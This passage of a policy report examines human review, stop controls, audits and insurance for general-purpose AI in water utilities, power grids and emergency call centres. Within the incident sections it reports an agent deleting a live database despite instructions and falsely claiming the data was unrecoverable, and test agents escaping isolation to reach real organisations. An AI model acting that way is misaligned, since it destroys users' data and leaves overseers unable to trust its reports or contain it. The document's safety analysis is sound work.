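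Planting test errors makes errors less rare for the reviewer. Airport scanners already insert fake weapons into some images to keep staff alert. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped volunteers keep finding rare ones afterwards, while several other remedies failed. The water utility could plant two wrong settings a day and have software block them even if the operator approves them. Over 30 days this would test the operator 60 times, while only about three real errors would occur. If the operator caught all 60, the miss rate for errors of the kinds planted would be at most about 5 percent by the 3/*n* rule.

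In the Pakistani trial, physicians with 20 hours of training could still be misled by wrong advice. Every participant had received the training, so the trial could not measure whether it helped. Practice with the actual tool and its typical mistakes might work better than a general course, but the trial did not compare the two.

Authority to refuse is necessary, but it doesn't make people notice errors. Chanda's physicians and those in Pakistan were free to reject any advice but often accepted wrong advice. In an experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If the water operator can approve a setting with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the software encourages approval.

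### Protection or someone to blame?

Some critics argue that human review mainly gives an organisation someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2022 Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people can't do what the policies require, and argued that the policies let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for flawed systems. An accident report at the invented utility could easily name the night operator who approved a bad dose, even if it was the operator's 90th approval of the shift.

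Defenders of human review can cite measured improvements. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists with AI assistance replaced a wrong diagnosis with a right one in 477 of 5,264 readings. Professionals also do not always copy AI output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no systematic difference between the clinical notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and those of physicians who did not, although the result would be the same if the physicians had ignored the chatbot.

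The critics and the defenders are partly measuring different things. The pathology trial shows that AI can improve a person's decisions, but a rule that requires human review rests on the assumption that a person can improve the AI's. The pathologists were right in 91.3 percent of the assisted readings, while the model's prediction was right in 97.7 percent. Chanda's figures show the same pattern. On these tasks, the average result was worse with a reviewer than with the model's answers alone.

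That is still not a good reason to remove the operator from the waterworks. A reviewer who rejects some good pump schedules but stops one poisonous dose may be well worth having, even if average performance gets worse. The operator can also learn things the model doesn't know, for example by seeing that the water is muddy or taking a sample with a separate instrument. Physicians who read the same written case as the model have no such advantage. Review is easiest to defend when the reviewer has independent information and enough time to use it, and the critics are largely right about reviewers who have neither.

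### What a rule would have to specify

OpenAI's rule requires human review of high-stakes actions but leaves most of the details open. To make review a real safeguard, a rule would have to settle at least the following:

- The review must come before the action, and the rule must say what happens if nobody responds. At the waterworks, conventional control should take over, and the proposed setting should not take effect by default.
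- The reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as a second chlorine sensor or the recording of an emergency call.
- There must be a limit on reviews per hour that takes the reviewer's other duties into account.
- The reviewer must be able to do the task without AI, and to reject an output as easily as approve it, without fear of punishment for the delay.
- The organisation must measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch, against a pass mark that it sets in advance.

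The utility could meet these conditions more easily if its operator reviewed fewer settings. Conventional software could pass small changes within a narrow safe range and send only the unusual ones to the operator. If this left five reviews a day, and those five included 80 percent of the wrong settings, about one in 60 reviewed settings would be wrong, instead of one in 1,000. The operator could spend 20 minutes on each in half the time that 100 two-minute reviews take. A wrong setting would still take effect without review about once every 50 days, but only within the narrow range. Under OpenAI's rule, the utility might need an exception for the 95 changes a day that nobody reviewed.

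## Deployments and incident reports

In the best-documented deployments, organisations keep AI away from their most dangerous decisions. A nuclear plant uses it to search documents, and a grid operator has been testing it on maintenance requests. Some emergency call centres go further and let software answer and end calls without a dispatcher. Most published results measure time or calls saved, not errors.

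### Plants and grids: systems that advise

In November 2024, Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), which runs the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, announced it would install a document-search system called Neutron Enterprise. Utility Dive reported that this would be the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant. The system helps workers navigate millions of pages of technical reports and regulations, according to The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used* (2025), and PG&E chose to introduce it in stages.

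Neutron is a borderline case of a general-purpose model. Its supplier, Atomic Canyon, calls its tools "purpose-built" and claims they handle nuclear terms in ways general-purpose AI cannot, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. But a general-purpose model doing the same job could fail in the same ways.

Gathering the documentation needed to repair one valve at the plant would typically take about 180 days. A plant official estimated in Business Insider (2026) that a team of the same size could do it within 40 days with Neutron. The estimate doesn't cover whether the system would miss documents. Engineers can check the documents it finds, but they probably wouldn't notice if it found only 495 of 500 relevant ones. PG&E could measure how many it misses by repeating old searches for which it already has a full list.

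Executives at Diablo Canyon and Atomic Canyon told Utility Dive that the system could eventually play a more direct role in plant construction and operations. The Markup reports that this prospect has led some lawmakers and AI experts to call for more guardrails. Years of good document searches would be weak evidence that the system is fit for such a role, because operators may have to act on a recommendation before they can look up its source.

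The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which manages most of the state's high-voltage grid, has been piloting a tool called Genie. Owners of power lines and power stations send CAISO requests to take equipment out of service, and staff check every request because a mistake can cause trouble on the live grid. Genie uses large language models to flag anomalies in these requests and recommend next steps, according to CAISO's Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*. Operators make the final decision.

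Genie uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant records and the model bases its answer on them. This makes hallucinations less likely and lets an operator check the procedure that the answer cites. The answer can still be wrong if the software retrieves the wrong procedure or the model misinterprets what it retrieves.

Genie's supplier, Open Access Technology International (OATI), began by meeting more than 200 CAISO staff, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. OATI then trained the models on past outages and wrote synthetic test cases. By July 2025, operators were testing four agents one at a time. One extracts keywords from requests, and another searches for similar past cases.

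Testing each agent separately makes it easier to locate a fault, but it doesn't show how one agent's error affects the next. If the keyword agent overlooks a transformer, the search agent may look up the wrong cases. OATI planned to test the agents together later.

The pilot's first measure of success is the time operators spend on reviews. If Genie reduces that time, it could mean that operators are working more efficiently or just that they are checking less carefully. Planting test errors and tracking whether operators catch them would help CAISO tell which is happening.

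OATI aimed to build Genie into CAISO's outage software by December 2025. In February 2026, DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last*, which announced a conference session sponsored by OATI, still described the tool as "being developed" with CAISO. CAISO's *California ISO 2025 year in review* calls the project a pilot. According to GovTech, CAISO sets the criteria for judging the tool, so its prospective user also decides whether it passes.

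Factories use general-purpose models closer to the equipment. In October 2024 Siemens announced that thyssenkrupp Automation Engineering, which builds production machinery, would adopt its Industrial Copilot to help engineers write code for controllers. Mistakes in the model's code can affect the running machine if the engineers don't find them first, even though the model itself doesn't control the machine. In the PLCWorld trial, models often failed at the harder controller-programming tasks.

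### Call centres: systems that act

In New Orleans, an AI system answers calls to 911, the US emergency number, only if all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported (Tyler, 2026, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*). The system asks whether the caller is reporting that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person. It tells callers who say "yes" that they may hang up unless they were in the crash or have more information.

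The emergency district says the AI directs emergency calls to people rather than handling them. But no dispatcher approves its decisions, so it has direct control over a small part of the service. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) describes how readers came to believe the system did much more.

The district's conditions exclude most calls in which a mistake could be serious, but a second crash close to the first remains a danger. A driver who sees a car hit the back of the traffic jam 150 metres away may think it is part of the same accident, answer "yes" and hang up. The district records these calls, so it could check for this. If staff listened to 300 randomly chosen recordings and found no missed emergency, the 3/*n* rule would put an upper bound of 1 percent on the rate of missed emergencies.

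At the San Diego County Sheriff's Office, dispatchers answer all 911 calls, while an AI system answers the non-emergency line, asks what the caller needs and routes the call, according to *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI* (Figueroa, 2026). If the system can't work out what to do, it puts the caller in the queue for a 911 dispatcher. It must also recognise emergencies, because some people with chest pain will call the wrong number. Police1's *How San Diego County uses AI to answer non-emergency calls* lists recognising emergencies among the abilities the office required.

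Arlington County, Virginia, used its automated system for non-emergency calls in a disaster before extending it to routine calls. When a severe storm led many people to call the non-emergency line about fallen trees and power cuts, software compared each caller's words with a list of phrases about storms. If it found a match and the caller agreed, it texted a link to an online form and ended the call. Kane explains in *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* that the county had first collected callers' own words for about 30 days to learn why they called. Callers heard an instruction to dial 911 in an emergency and could opt out at several points to reach a person.

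This matching is much narrower than a general-purpose model. Its weakness is that the phrase "a tree fell" fits both a blocked pavement and a tree on an occupied car. A storm can also cut off the internet connection that a caller needs to open the form. The county has been preparing a more capable bot that talks with callers in their own language, but will restrict the bot's information to the county's public web pages and similar material.

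Other centres have started with minor calls. Fairfax County (2025) limited its test to calls that needed no police, fire or medical response. In Lake County, Indiana, an AI call taker handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026).

Seattle's Fire Department took a bigger risk in 2023, when it began using AI on live 911 medical calls, though the model may not have been general-purpose. According to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), a city technology officer had warned in a 2019 memo of bias related to accents, disabilities and race, and the department did not address this bias before it started using the system. Experts now want the department to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation.

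Suspending the system would do harm if the AI helps dispatchers recognise emergencies, but nobody can judge how much without an evaluation. If the department has kept recordings, it could compare the system's accuracy across groups of callers. If the AI missed 5 percent of serious cases in one group and 10 percent in another, the department would need about 430 serious calls from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A few weeks of calls might not include that many from people with a particular accent, so the department has good reason to start collecting calls before launch.

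### What the published results measure

| Organisation | Published result | Source of the claim | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diablo Canyon | 40 days to gather documents instead of 180 | Plant official, in Business Insider | Missed or outdated documents |
| New Orleans | "A success" | The emergency district, in Tyler | Emergencies among the calls the AI ended |
| San Diego | Almost 20% of non-emergency calls diverted from 911 dispatchers after a week | Sheriff's Office, in Figueroa | Emergencies sent to the wrong place |
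| San Diego | 71% "deflection rate" | The vendor, Motorola Solutions | Emergencies sent to the wrong place |
| Arlington | 22,167 fewer administrative calls in six months | The county's operations manager, Kane | Calls matched to the wrong topic |

The two San Diego figures are hard to compare. The office's figure covers the first week, and the vendor may count any call that avoids a dispatcher, including one that goes to a remote worker. The figures are also based on different totals. Motorola Solutions gives 250,000 non-emergency calls a year (about 685 a day), while Police1 reports 1,200 to 1,800 a day.

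The Sheriff's Office also reported that callers who still needed a dispatcher waited an average of 128 seconds on one Tuesday, compared with 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. A 39 percent drop would be valuable if the AI caused it, but a comparison of just two days can't rule out other causes, such as a change in staffing or a quiet afternoon.

Arlington's figure probably overstates the AI's effect. The county compared the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022, and between those periods it also hired a company to handle notices about towed cars. Those notices accounted for 19,318 calls in 2022. If the company took over all of them, that alone would explain about 9,700 of the 22,167 calls, or 44 percent.

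Kane also counts 74,601 "workflow interactions" over almost nine months and uses them to project 103,928 diverted calls a year. But a caller can enter a workflow and then opt out, so not every interaction diverts a call. The paper gives no rate of wrong matches, although the county could estimate one by calling back a sample of people who received a link.

### How common are these uses?

There is no reliable count of how many infrastructure operators use general-purpose models, or how many let the models control equipment. The extent of AI use by Connecticut's utilities is not public, so the state's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the utilities regulator in October 2026 to investigate it, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). They want details of each system and how people oversee it.

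On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The utilities must then report twice a year, and the commission will use their answers to consider future rules, as WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports. These answers should be better evidence than a voluntary survey, because utilities with embarrassing answers can't decline to take part.

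The commission defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A forecast of electricity demand, a customer-service chatbot and an agent that runs pumps would each count as one entry, so a total of 50 systems would be a poor measure of danger. The commission plans to look at the types of AI, but it should also ask what each system does if nobody responds to its output.

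An inventory can also omit uses that the utility doesn't know about, such as an engineer's personal chatbot account or a model inside a supplier's product.

In December 2024, US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI and identified 227 of them as affecting safety or people's rights. The agencies classified their own systems, and the list included every kind of AI but left out the Defense Department. Little can be inferred from the list about language models at local utilities, but it shows that a government can collect such information.

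### Wrong outputs in live use

Speech recognition is one of the clearest examples of a general-purpose model's errors entering important work. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians had begun using a note-taking tool based on Whisper, OpenAI's speech model. Whisper sometimes produces sentences that nobody spoke. Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found made-up text in roughly 1 percent of the recordings they tested, and more often for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder.

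The tool's supplier deleted the original recordings to protect data, so clinicians couldn't check a suspicious sentence against the audio. At the same rate, a call centre that receives 1,000 calls a day would have about ten such transcripts daily. Newer speech models may do better, but a centre can find out only if it keeps its recordings.

In July 2025, an AI agent from the company Replit deleted a live database to which it had direct access. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the agent and had told it to make no changes. After the deletion, the agent wrongly reported that he could not restore the data.

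Nobody was hurt, and Lemkin recovered the records. But his instruction failed as a safeguard because it was only more text for the model to process. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, the kind of independent limit that engineers recommend for pumps. Waterworks operators could also face false reports like the one Lemkin received, since an agent asked whether a fault is fixed may give a confident wrong answer.

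### When a supplier's service stops

On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API, which businesses use to access its models, failed for more than four hours. OpenAI said that new monitoring software had overloaded the systems that manage its servers. The overload also locked engineers out of the tools they needed to remove the software. OpenAI had tested the software on a smaller group of servers, where the problem did not appear.

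An AI outage does more damage at a call centre that depends more on AI. Suppose a centre like San Diego's receives 1,100 non-emergency calls a day and loses its AI system for long enough that about 200 calls arrive. If the AI normally diverted 20 percent of calls, dispatchers would have to take about 40 extra. If it diverted 71 percent, they would have to take about 140 extra, possibly with fewer staff than before.

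Failures in the cloud services that AI systems run on matter too. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud company disrupted many services for about 15 hours, including Amazon Connect, a call-centre product that Arlington uses. Kane's figures end in February 2025, so they can't show whether the county's line was affected. A centre could buy its AI from one company and its backup from another and still lose both if they ran in the same data centres.

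In July 2024, a faulty routine update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted 911 centres in several US states. The incident did not involve language models, but an emergency call centre that uses a remote model adds another supplier whose mistakes can quickly disrupt its work.

### A safeguard left to a partner

In 2026 Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI models had reached real organisations during tests that should have been isolated. The tests were misconfigured, and the developers had relied on a partner for the safeguard that failed. The people who order a test may believe its environment is isolated when it is still connected to the internet.

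These developers employ far more security specialists than a small utility, and they still relied on a barrier that failed. The invented water utility would be doing much the same if it accepted its integrator's assurance that the agent can't bypass the server that checks its commands. Even if a contract makes the integrator responsible for that barrier, the utility would still have to check that it works by attempting a forbidden connection from the agent's side and confirming that it fails. It would have to repeat the test whenever the integrator changes the network.

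### Why silence is weak evidence

Even if there were no public reports of AI accidents at waterworks or power plants, accidents could still have happened. A utility may keep an accident quiet because it fears lawsuits, and its supplier may do so because it fears losing customers. The people affected may also never learn that an AI system was involved. For example, if an AI triage system ranks a heart attack too low and the patient dies, the family may assume the ambulance was busy.

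A year without public reports of harmful errors can be weak evidence of safety. Suppose 20 utilities run an agent like the one in the water example, and each has a harmful error once in ten years, or two a year in total. If one error in ten becomes public, the chance of a year with no public report is about 82 percent. If the agents were ten times safer, it would be about 98 percent, so a year without reports barely helps to tell the two cases apart.

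Published incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate either. Three missed emergencies in New Orleans would be 1% of the calls the AI ended if it had ended 300, but 0.001% if it had ended 300,000. Assessing the AI's effect would also require comparing these incidents with what would have happened without it, since callers can also come to harm when they wait too long for an overworked dispatcher.

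The record also omits many successes, because news stories rarely cover a dispatcher correcting a bad transcript or a controller rejecting a dangerous dose. Suppliers do publicise successes, but they publish their best customers' results and sponsor conference sessions about them. The most useful evidence is in routine logs of rejected settings, corrected transcripts and misdirected calls. Organisations already hold much of this information but rarely have to disclose it.

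## Who verifies the safeguards

Verification means that someone who can see the evidence checks that a required safeguard exists and works. Outsiders rarely see the logs that would show whether safeguards work. Developers write many of the rules but also see little of this evidence. The audit measures that US governments introduced in 2026 mostly apply to developers, and seldom to the places where customers use the models.

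### Who can check each safeguard

The table shows what each party could check at a site like the invented waterworks if it had access and chose to look.

| Safeguard | Developer | Integrator | Deploying organisation | Regulator | Outside auditor | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Almost nothing | Approval times and rejections in its logs | How many planted errors its reviewers catch | Logs, staffing and training records | A fresh set of planted errors | Results the customer supplies |
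| Stop control | Nothing | That it works at installation | That it works today | A demonstration | A surprise test | A test in front of its engineer |
| Independent limits | Rejected commands, if the product reports them | The design and the original settings | Current settings and the response to forbidden commands | Settings and test records | The response to forbidden commands; shared sensors | Settings, if it sends an engineer |
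| Fallback | Only that messages have stopped | The automatic switch to conventional control | A full drill with its own staff | Drill records and staffing | A drill it observes | Drill records and past claims |
| Tests before use | Its own tests of the model | Its tests of the product | Tests at its own site | Test records | Methods and raw results | A summary |

If the waterworks' night operator presses the stop button, the developer sees the product stop sending readings. The developer would see the same thing if the button had only cut the connection to the model and left the chlorine pump running at its last setting. Someone standing next to the pump could tell the difference in seconds.

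The utility is in the best position to check all five safeguards, but it has reasons not to. A failed test means repairs, overtime and perhaps a month without the agent, and a utility with two technicians may never find time to test. An outside auditor could check almost as much, but only if somebody hires one and gives them access.

### How developers enforce their policies

Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors how customers use its models, and the company's software can block some outputs as the model produces them. Security and life-science researchers can apply to verification programmes that adjust these blocks for legitimate work. Anthropic names no similar programme for customers who connect its models to pumps, presses or vehicles. OpenAI lets customers appeal if they think it has enforced its policy wrongly, but a utility that lost access would need conventional control until its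 appeal succeeded.

Monitoring still detects forbidden requests more easily than it detects missing safeguards. In a statement that Amnesty International published in June, OpenAI (2026) described both restrictions on how commercial customers use its services and safeguards in its models. Safeguards in a model can make it refuse to help with a crime, but they can't provide a night operator if one is missing.

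Three common arrangements limit the developer's view further:

- **Private hosting.** A developer sees nothing when a customer runs the model on its own computers. If a cloud company runs the model, the developer may depend on that company's monitoring.
- **Resellers.** A reseller may send the requests of many customers through one account, so the developer can't easily tell which of them come from a waterworks.
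- **Limits on stored data.** Under a "zero data retention" setting, the developer doesn't keep the content of messages. Software can still scan each message as it arrives, but nobody can go back and notice that an agent raised the chlorine dose by 1 percent 100 times in a row.

Customers have good reasons to want these arrangements. A utility may not want details of its control system stored on another company's servers, where intruders could steal them. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists zero data retention among the protections for outside evaluations of its own models.

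Developers regularly announce that they have banned accounts for hacking or fraud. The closest public case involving physical equipment was in January 2025, when OpenAI cut off an engineer who had used its model to aim and fire a motorised rifle by voice command and had posted videos of it online. No developer appears to have announced action against a customer for running dangerous equipment without a stop control, a safe state or human review. Anthropic's rules for such equipment only took effect on 12 November 2026, and developers may also settle matters privately. The lack of announcements therefore doesn't prove that nobody enforces the rules, but it gives careless customers little reason to expect to be caught.

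In a statement about its agreement with the US Defense Department, OpenAI criticised other developers that "relied primarily on usage policies" as safeguards in national security work. The same criticism applies to OpenAI's requirement for human review at an ordinary waterworks, because OpenAI depends largely on the customer to comply.

### Certification and product assessment

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. Anthropic is certified to it. An outside certification body reviews a company's documents and interviews its staff before certifying it, then returns for shorter audits in later years. The company chooses and pays the certification body.

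An integrator's certificate could show that the integrator has a procedure for setting dose limits, but not that a technician at a particular waterworks followed it and set the minimum.

The PIP breast implant scandal showed how large this gap can be. The French manufacturer filled implants with industrial silicone for years while the German company TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier in TÜV's position had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, but had to act on signs of a problem.

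Product-safety assessors look at a specific device. Under IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, the more a plant relies on the device, the more independent the assessor must be. An independent person may be enough for SIL 1, the lowest integrity level, while SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. The manufacturer usually pays for the assessment. An assessor could examine the design and failure data of the controller that enforces the dose limit, which would provide much better evidence than a management certificate.

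However, the certificate normally covers only the device as its manufacturer supplied it. If a technician later enters the wrong maximum dose, the certificate remains valid even though the limit is useless. The model behind the agent has no comparable certificate, and the EU's AI Act will let most providers in this field assess their own systems.

### Government inspectors and incident reports

Every three to five years, state inspectors in the US visit utilities that treat surface water. They examine the treatment process, the pumps and their controls, and whether the operators are qualified. Taxes and utility fees pay for the inspections. An inspector can ask for a demonstration of a stop button, but the rules have no specific provisions for AI. An AI agent installed the week after a visit could also run for years before the next one.

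Extending these visits to cover digital equipment has already proved difficult. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to include cyber security in them. Three states sued with the support of two water industry associations, a federal appeals court suspended the instruction, and the EPA withdrew it that October. The opponents argued, among other things, that the agency had skipped the required rulemaking procedure and that state inspectors lacked the expertise.

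Inspections find problems that paperwork misses. Larger US water utilities must assess their risks, write emergency plans and certify to the EPA that they have done so. In May 2024 the EPA reported that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since the previous September did not fully comply with these requirements. The agency may have chosen utilities it already suspected, so the figure can't be applied to all of them, but it is a reason not to accept a utility's own certification as proof.

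Incident reports cost less than inspections but come after the harm. From January 2027, Illinois will require developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Carahsoft, a software reseller. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that President Trump created in October, has also told AI companies to report incidents.

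These reports are unlikely to cover ordinary mistakes at a customer's plant. Illinois largely copied a Californian law on catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps build a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack without human oversight or escapes its developer's control. An agent that set the chlorine too low after heavy rain would have done none of these things, even if several hundred people fell ill. The Illinois law also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. In a dispute over the water agent, the developer could blame the integrator's software.

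The duty also falls on the developer, which may know the least. The utility would learn of the illness first, and the Illinois law does not require the utility to tell the developer.

### Insurers

Insurers have a financial reason to inspect safeguards, because they pay when one fails. Since the nineteenth century, American insurers have sent engineers to examine the steam boilers they cover, and many states accept an insurer's licensed inspector for legally required inspections.

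The same approach could pay for itself at the waterworks. In the earlier calculation, the expected interval between accidents fell from 274 years to 25 when the agent and the dose limit shared a chlorine sensor. If each accident cost $3 million, the insurer would expect to pay about $11,000 a year without the shared sensor and $120,000 with it. That difference would easily justify a $5,000 visit that found the shared sensor.

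But some insurers may prefer not to cover AI at all. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion, which applies to any use of AI, for some of its policies for company directors and professional firms.

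An insurer that has excluded AI has no reason to inspect the agent. The utility would then have to pay the $2.88 million that the standard contracts left it with in the earlier example, and it might not discover the exclusion until it made a claim. Insurers can defend the exclusions by arguing that they have too few past claims to set a price. A few companies now sell insurance specifically for AI failures, which gives them a reason to collect claims data. But an insurer may rely on a questionnaire, and a question such as "Do you have a dose limit?" would not have revealed the missing minimum.

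### The audit measures of 2026

Illinois passed the strongest of the new measures, SB 315. It applies to large-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

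According to *SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), the auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary material and must report significant departures from the law, the quality of the developer's internal controls and any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary. Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work.

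The auditor examines the developer's compliance with the law, particularly its plan for catastrophic risks. If that plan relied on the usage policy, an auditor could reasonably ask how the developer enforces the policy. But the auditor would have no reason to visit a customer to test a stop button.

California took a voluntary approach with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. SB 813 requires a state agency to set up a system for selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters, it bans auditors from auditing a company in which they have a financial interest and from accepting a job at a company they are auditing.

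SB 813 covers AI systems as well as models, so it could apply to an individual deployment. The hypothetical integrator could hire one of the approved organisations to assess the water agent, and a utility could make this a condition of purchase. But companies could already commission independent tests, as the trade publication CIO Dive notes, and the new law doesn't require anyone to do so.

Under an early version of SB 813, if someone sued a developer over injury or damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified at the time. Lawmakers removed this presumption. It might have persuaded many developers to seek certification, but it would also have made it harder for residents to win compensation when the certifier had missed the problem.

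The federal measure is weaker still. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The government did not appoint a common auditor or choose a test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so two companies could pass very different audits.

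On 3 December the signatories met the task force and agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their announced aim is to ensure that models don't enter computer systems "in unexpected ways". The water agent is supposed to be in the utility's system, so such a control would not catch a wrong dose.

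The task force could eventually look at deployments, because it is due to consult critical infrastructure operators for a report on AI's risks and opportunities. It has 120 days to produce the report, so the report is due in about February 2027.

Two developers have also promised to embed third-party evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Such evaluators could see a developer's training runs and internal incidents, which outsiders normally can't, and confirm that the developer investigates misuse. But they would work at the developer's offices in San Francisco, so they would not see the pumps or other equipment at the sites where a model is used.

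### Who pays the evaluator

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. That amount is more than three times what the invented utility pays for its control product in a year.

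METR also used a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. This may have been the only practical way to read so many records, but a related model might share a blind spot with the one under investigation. Free access also leaves an evaluator dependent on the goodwill of the company it examines, even if the evaluator's conclusion is honest.

Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, so that they don't rely on any single developer, and wants governments to explore licensing them. Two members of Congress have drafted a bill under which a federal centre would license auditors and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. Both proposals concern developers, so neither would fund on-site checks where the models are used, such as at a waterworks.

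### Proposals for checking deployments

In an essay of June 2026, Amodei argued that governments should treat the most capable models like aircraft, with mandatory tests and the power to block a release. The comparison leaves out part of aviation regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs, but it also certifies the airlines, pilots and mechanics that keep aircraft safe in service. The audits of 2026 resemble a design approval for a model, but there is not yet any similar certification for the organisations and people responsible for keeping it safe in use.

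Registration would be the easiest first step. An integrator would tell the developer or a regulator where a system runs, what it can change without approval and who can stop it. This wouldn't prove that the stop control works. A list of waterworks run by AI would also interest attackers, so its holder would have to keep the details secret. But if a developer discovered that its model set chlorine doses too low after storms, it would know whom to warn. OpenAI gave up this ability when it stopped registering applications.

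Pre-approval goes further, because someone must examine the evidence before the agent starts. The obvious objection is that this causes delay. Suppose 1,000 utilities want such an agent and each assessment takes five working days. At 200 working days a year, the assessments would occupy 25 assessors for a year. If the developer changed the model twice a year and every utility needed a full reassessment each time, the work would occupy 50 assessors permanently.

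Approving the safeguards separately from the model would avoid most of that work. A new model doesn't change the stop button or the controller's limits, so the assessor would need to re-examine only the tests that depend on the model. While waiting for approval, a utility could use the system for decision support and keep running on its conventional controls. Delay is harder to justify where an AI system could save lives immediately, for example at an emergency centre that leaves many calls unanswered. A short provisional approval with close monitoring would suit such a case better.

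Cost is a serious problem for small utilities, and sharing test evidence would reduce it. If 20 utilities each paid $50,000 to test the same product, they would spend $1 million. If the integrator paid for one full $50,000 test and each utility spent $5,000 on checking its own limits, sensors and fallback, the total would be $150,000. But a mistake in the shared test would affect all 20 plants, so a different assessor should repeat part of it.

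Buyers need to know which conditions the tests covered, how many trials they included and what went wrong. Integrators may object that test reports contain trade secrets or would help an attacker, but they can leave out details buyers don't need, such as the model's instructions and the plant's network addresses. Similarly, under Anthropic's proposal for evaluators of developers, evaluators could not disclose confidential technical information but would otherwise be largely free to publish their criticisms. Incident reporting could follow the example of aviation, where pilots send confidential reports to NASA and receive limited protection from penalties. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons.

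The most difficult objection is that too few people are qualified. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, have called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". The Chamber also opposed an earlier version of SB 813 because seven commissioners would have had to oversee standards for fields as different as healthcare and transport.

Most of the safeguards don't require one person to judge both a language model and a waterworks. The Chamber is right that few people could do that. An engineer who already tests pump controls can send forbidden commands to the dose limiter, press the stop button and watch a fallback drill. A government could license such engineers to assess deployments after a short course on AI, and leave the few model specialists to examine the integrator's tests. Emergency call centres would need a different kind of assessor, because their main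 safeguard is a dispatcher's judgement. That assessor would mostly plant difficult calls and count how many the dispatchers caught.
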